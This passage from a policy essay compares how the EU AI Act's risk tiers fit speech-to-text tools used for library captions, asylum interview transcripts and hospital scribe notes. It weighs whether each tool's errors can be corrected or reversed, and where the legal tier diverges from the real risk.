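| Can the affected person correct the output? | Yes | Partly | Sometimes |
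| Is the harm reversible? | Almost always | Often not | Usually, with fatal exceptions |
| Risk that the answers suggest | Low | High | Medium |
| Legal position under the AI Act | Not high-risk | Exempt as preparatory under the draft | Depends on medical-device law |

The questions don't add up to a score. A recording, for example, protects nobody if no reviewer understands the language.

### Captions at a public lecture

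Suppose a city library uses live captions for a one-hour history lecture. The speaker says about 9,000 words, and the software has a word error rate of 5%, so the captions contain about 450 errors. One of them turns "the treaty was not ratified" into "the treaty was now ratified".

Most of the audience heard the original, but a deaf visitor who relies on the captions has no other version during the lecture. The visitor can still ask the speaker, look up the treaty or watch the library's recording with corrected captions. Nobody will make a decision about the visitor based on that sentence. If a newspaper quotes the error, the historian can point to the recording.

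The use is outside Annex III, so the law and the five questions lead to the same result. Heavy duties would probably do harm here, because the library might stop offering captions, and the deaf visitor would then lose access to the lecture.

The answers change if the library hosts a planning hearing the next evening and files the captions as the official minutes. If a caption error makes a resident who objected to a demolition appear to have supported it, the council may rely on that error months later. A rule based on the role of the output would treat the two evenings differently, even though the software and its error rate are the same. The present rule probably would not, because Annex III doesn't list planning hearings.

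### The asylum interview

In the invented asylum case, the decision-maker wasn't at the interview and doesn't speak Dari, so they know the applicant's account only from the English text and can't check it against the audio themselves. This is the main reason for concern, and it would remain even if the software were considerably better.

EU law also protects the applicant outside the AI Act. The Asylum Procedure Regulation, which has applied since June 2026, requires an audio recording of the interview. It also generally gives applicants a chance to comment on mistranslations and misunderstandings in the report or transcript before the authority decides.

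Suppose an interpreter reads the English transcript back to the applicant in Dari. This catches one of the three errors. The applicant hears "I saw who took my brother that night" and objects at once, which reveals the missing "not". The wrong "he" goes unnoticed because the interpreter translates it back into *u*. The omission of "the neighbour said" also goes unnoticed because it occurs only in the summary, and the right to comment covers the interview report or transcript but apparently not an internal summary.

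An office could close part of that gap by reading the summary aloud to the applicant. At 130 words a minute, a 600-word summary takes less than five minutes to read, compared with about an hour and a half for a 12,000-word transcript. The applicant could then say that the neighbour was the source of the claim about the radio, or that the summary leaves out the checkpoint. To address the pronoun problem, the software would have to flag words whose gender the Dari doesn't specify.

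The harm can be hard to reverse. An appeal can overturn a refusal, but the judge may hold the apparent contradiction against the applicant, and a person who has returned to danger may not get another chance. The European Commission's draft would exempt the tool, which is the clearest mismatch between tier and risk of the three cases. The draft bases the exemption on the tool not producing outputs such as credibility scores or recommendations, but the danger comes from how much the decision-maker depends on its text.

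### The hospital AI scribe

The doctor reviewing a scribe's note is in a much better position to catch errors, having been in the room. The doctor also usually shares a language with the patient and can often check the draft within hours. If the patient said that penicillin gives them a rash and the note says "no known allergies", the doctor has a fair chance of noticing. That chance is lower by the end of a busy day. It is also lower if the two spoke through a translation app, because the doctor then knows only the app's version of what the patient said.

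Once the doctor has signed the note and the hospital has deleted the audio, the note is the only record. Patients can correct some errors if they see the note. Most know their own allergies, though fewer would notice a wrong dose, and a patient with dementia may notice nothing. Most errors are reversible because a pharmacist or another doctor can still intervene, but an allergy missing from the note can kill a patient before anybody checks.

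These answers put the scribe between the other two cases. They depend heavily on the hospital, whereas the legal tier depends on the manufacturer's stated purpose.

The law can therefore put two equally risky scribes in different tiers because they are marketed differently. It can also put the same scribe in the same tier at two hospitals where the risks are very different. One hospital might delete the audio at once and never show patients their notes, while the other keeps the audio for two weeks and sends each patient the note with a request to check the medicines and allergies. The second hospital is much more likely to find the missing penicillin allergy before someone prescribes the drug.
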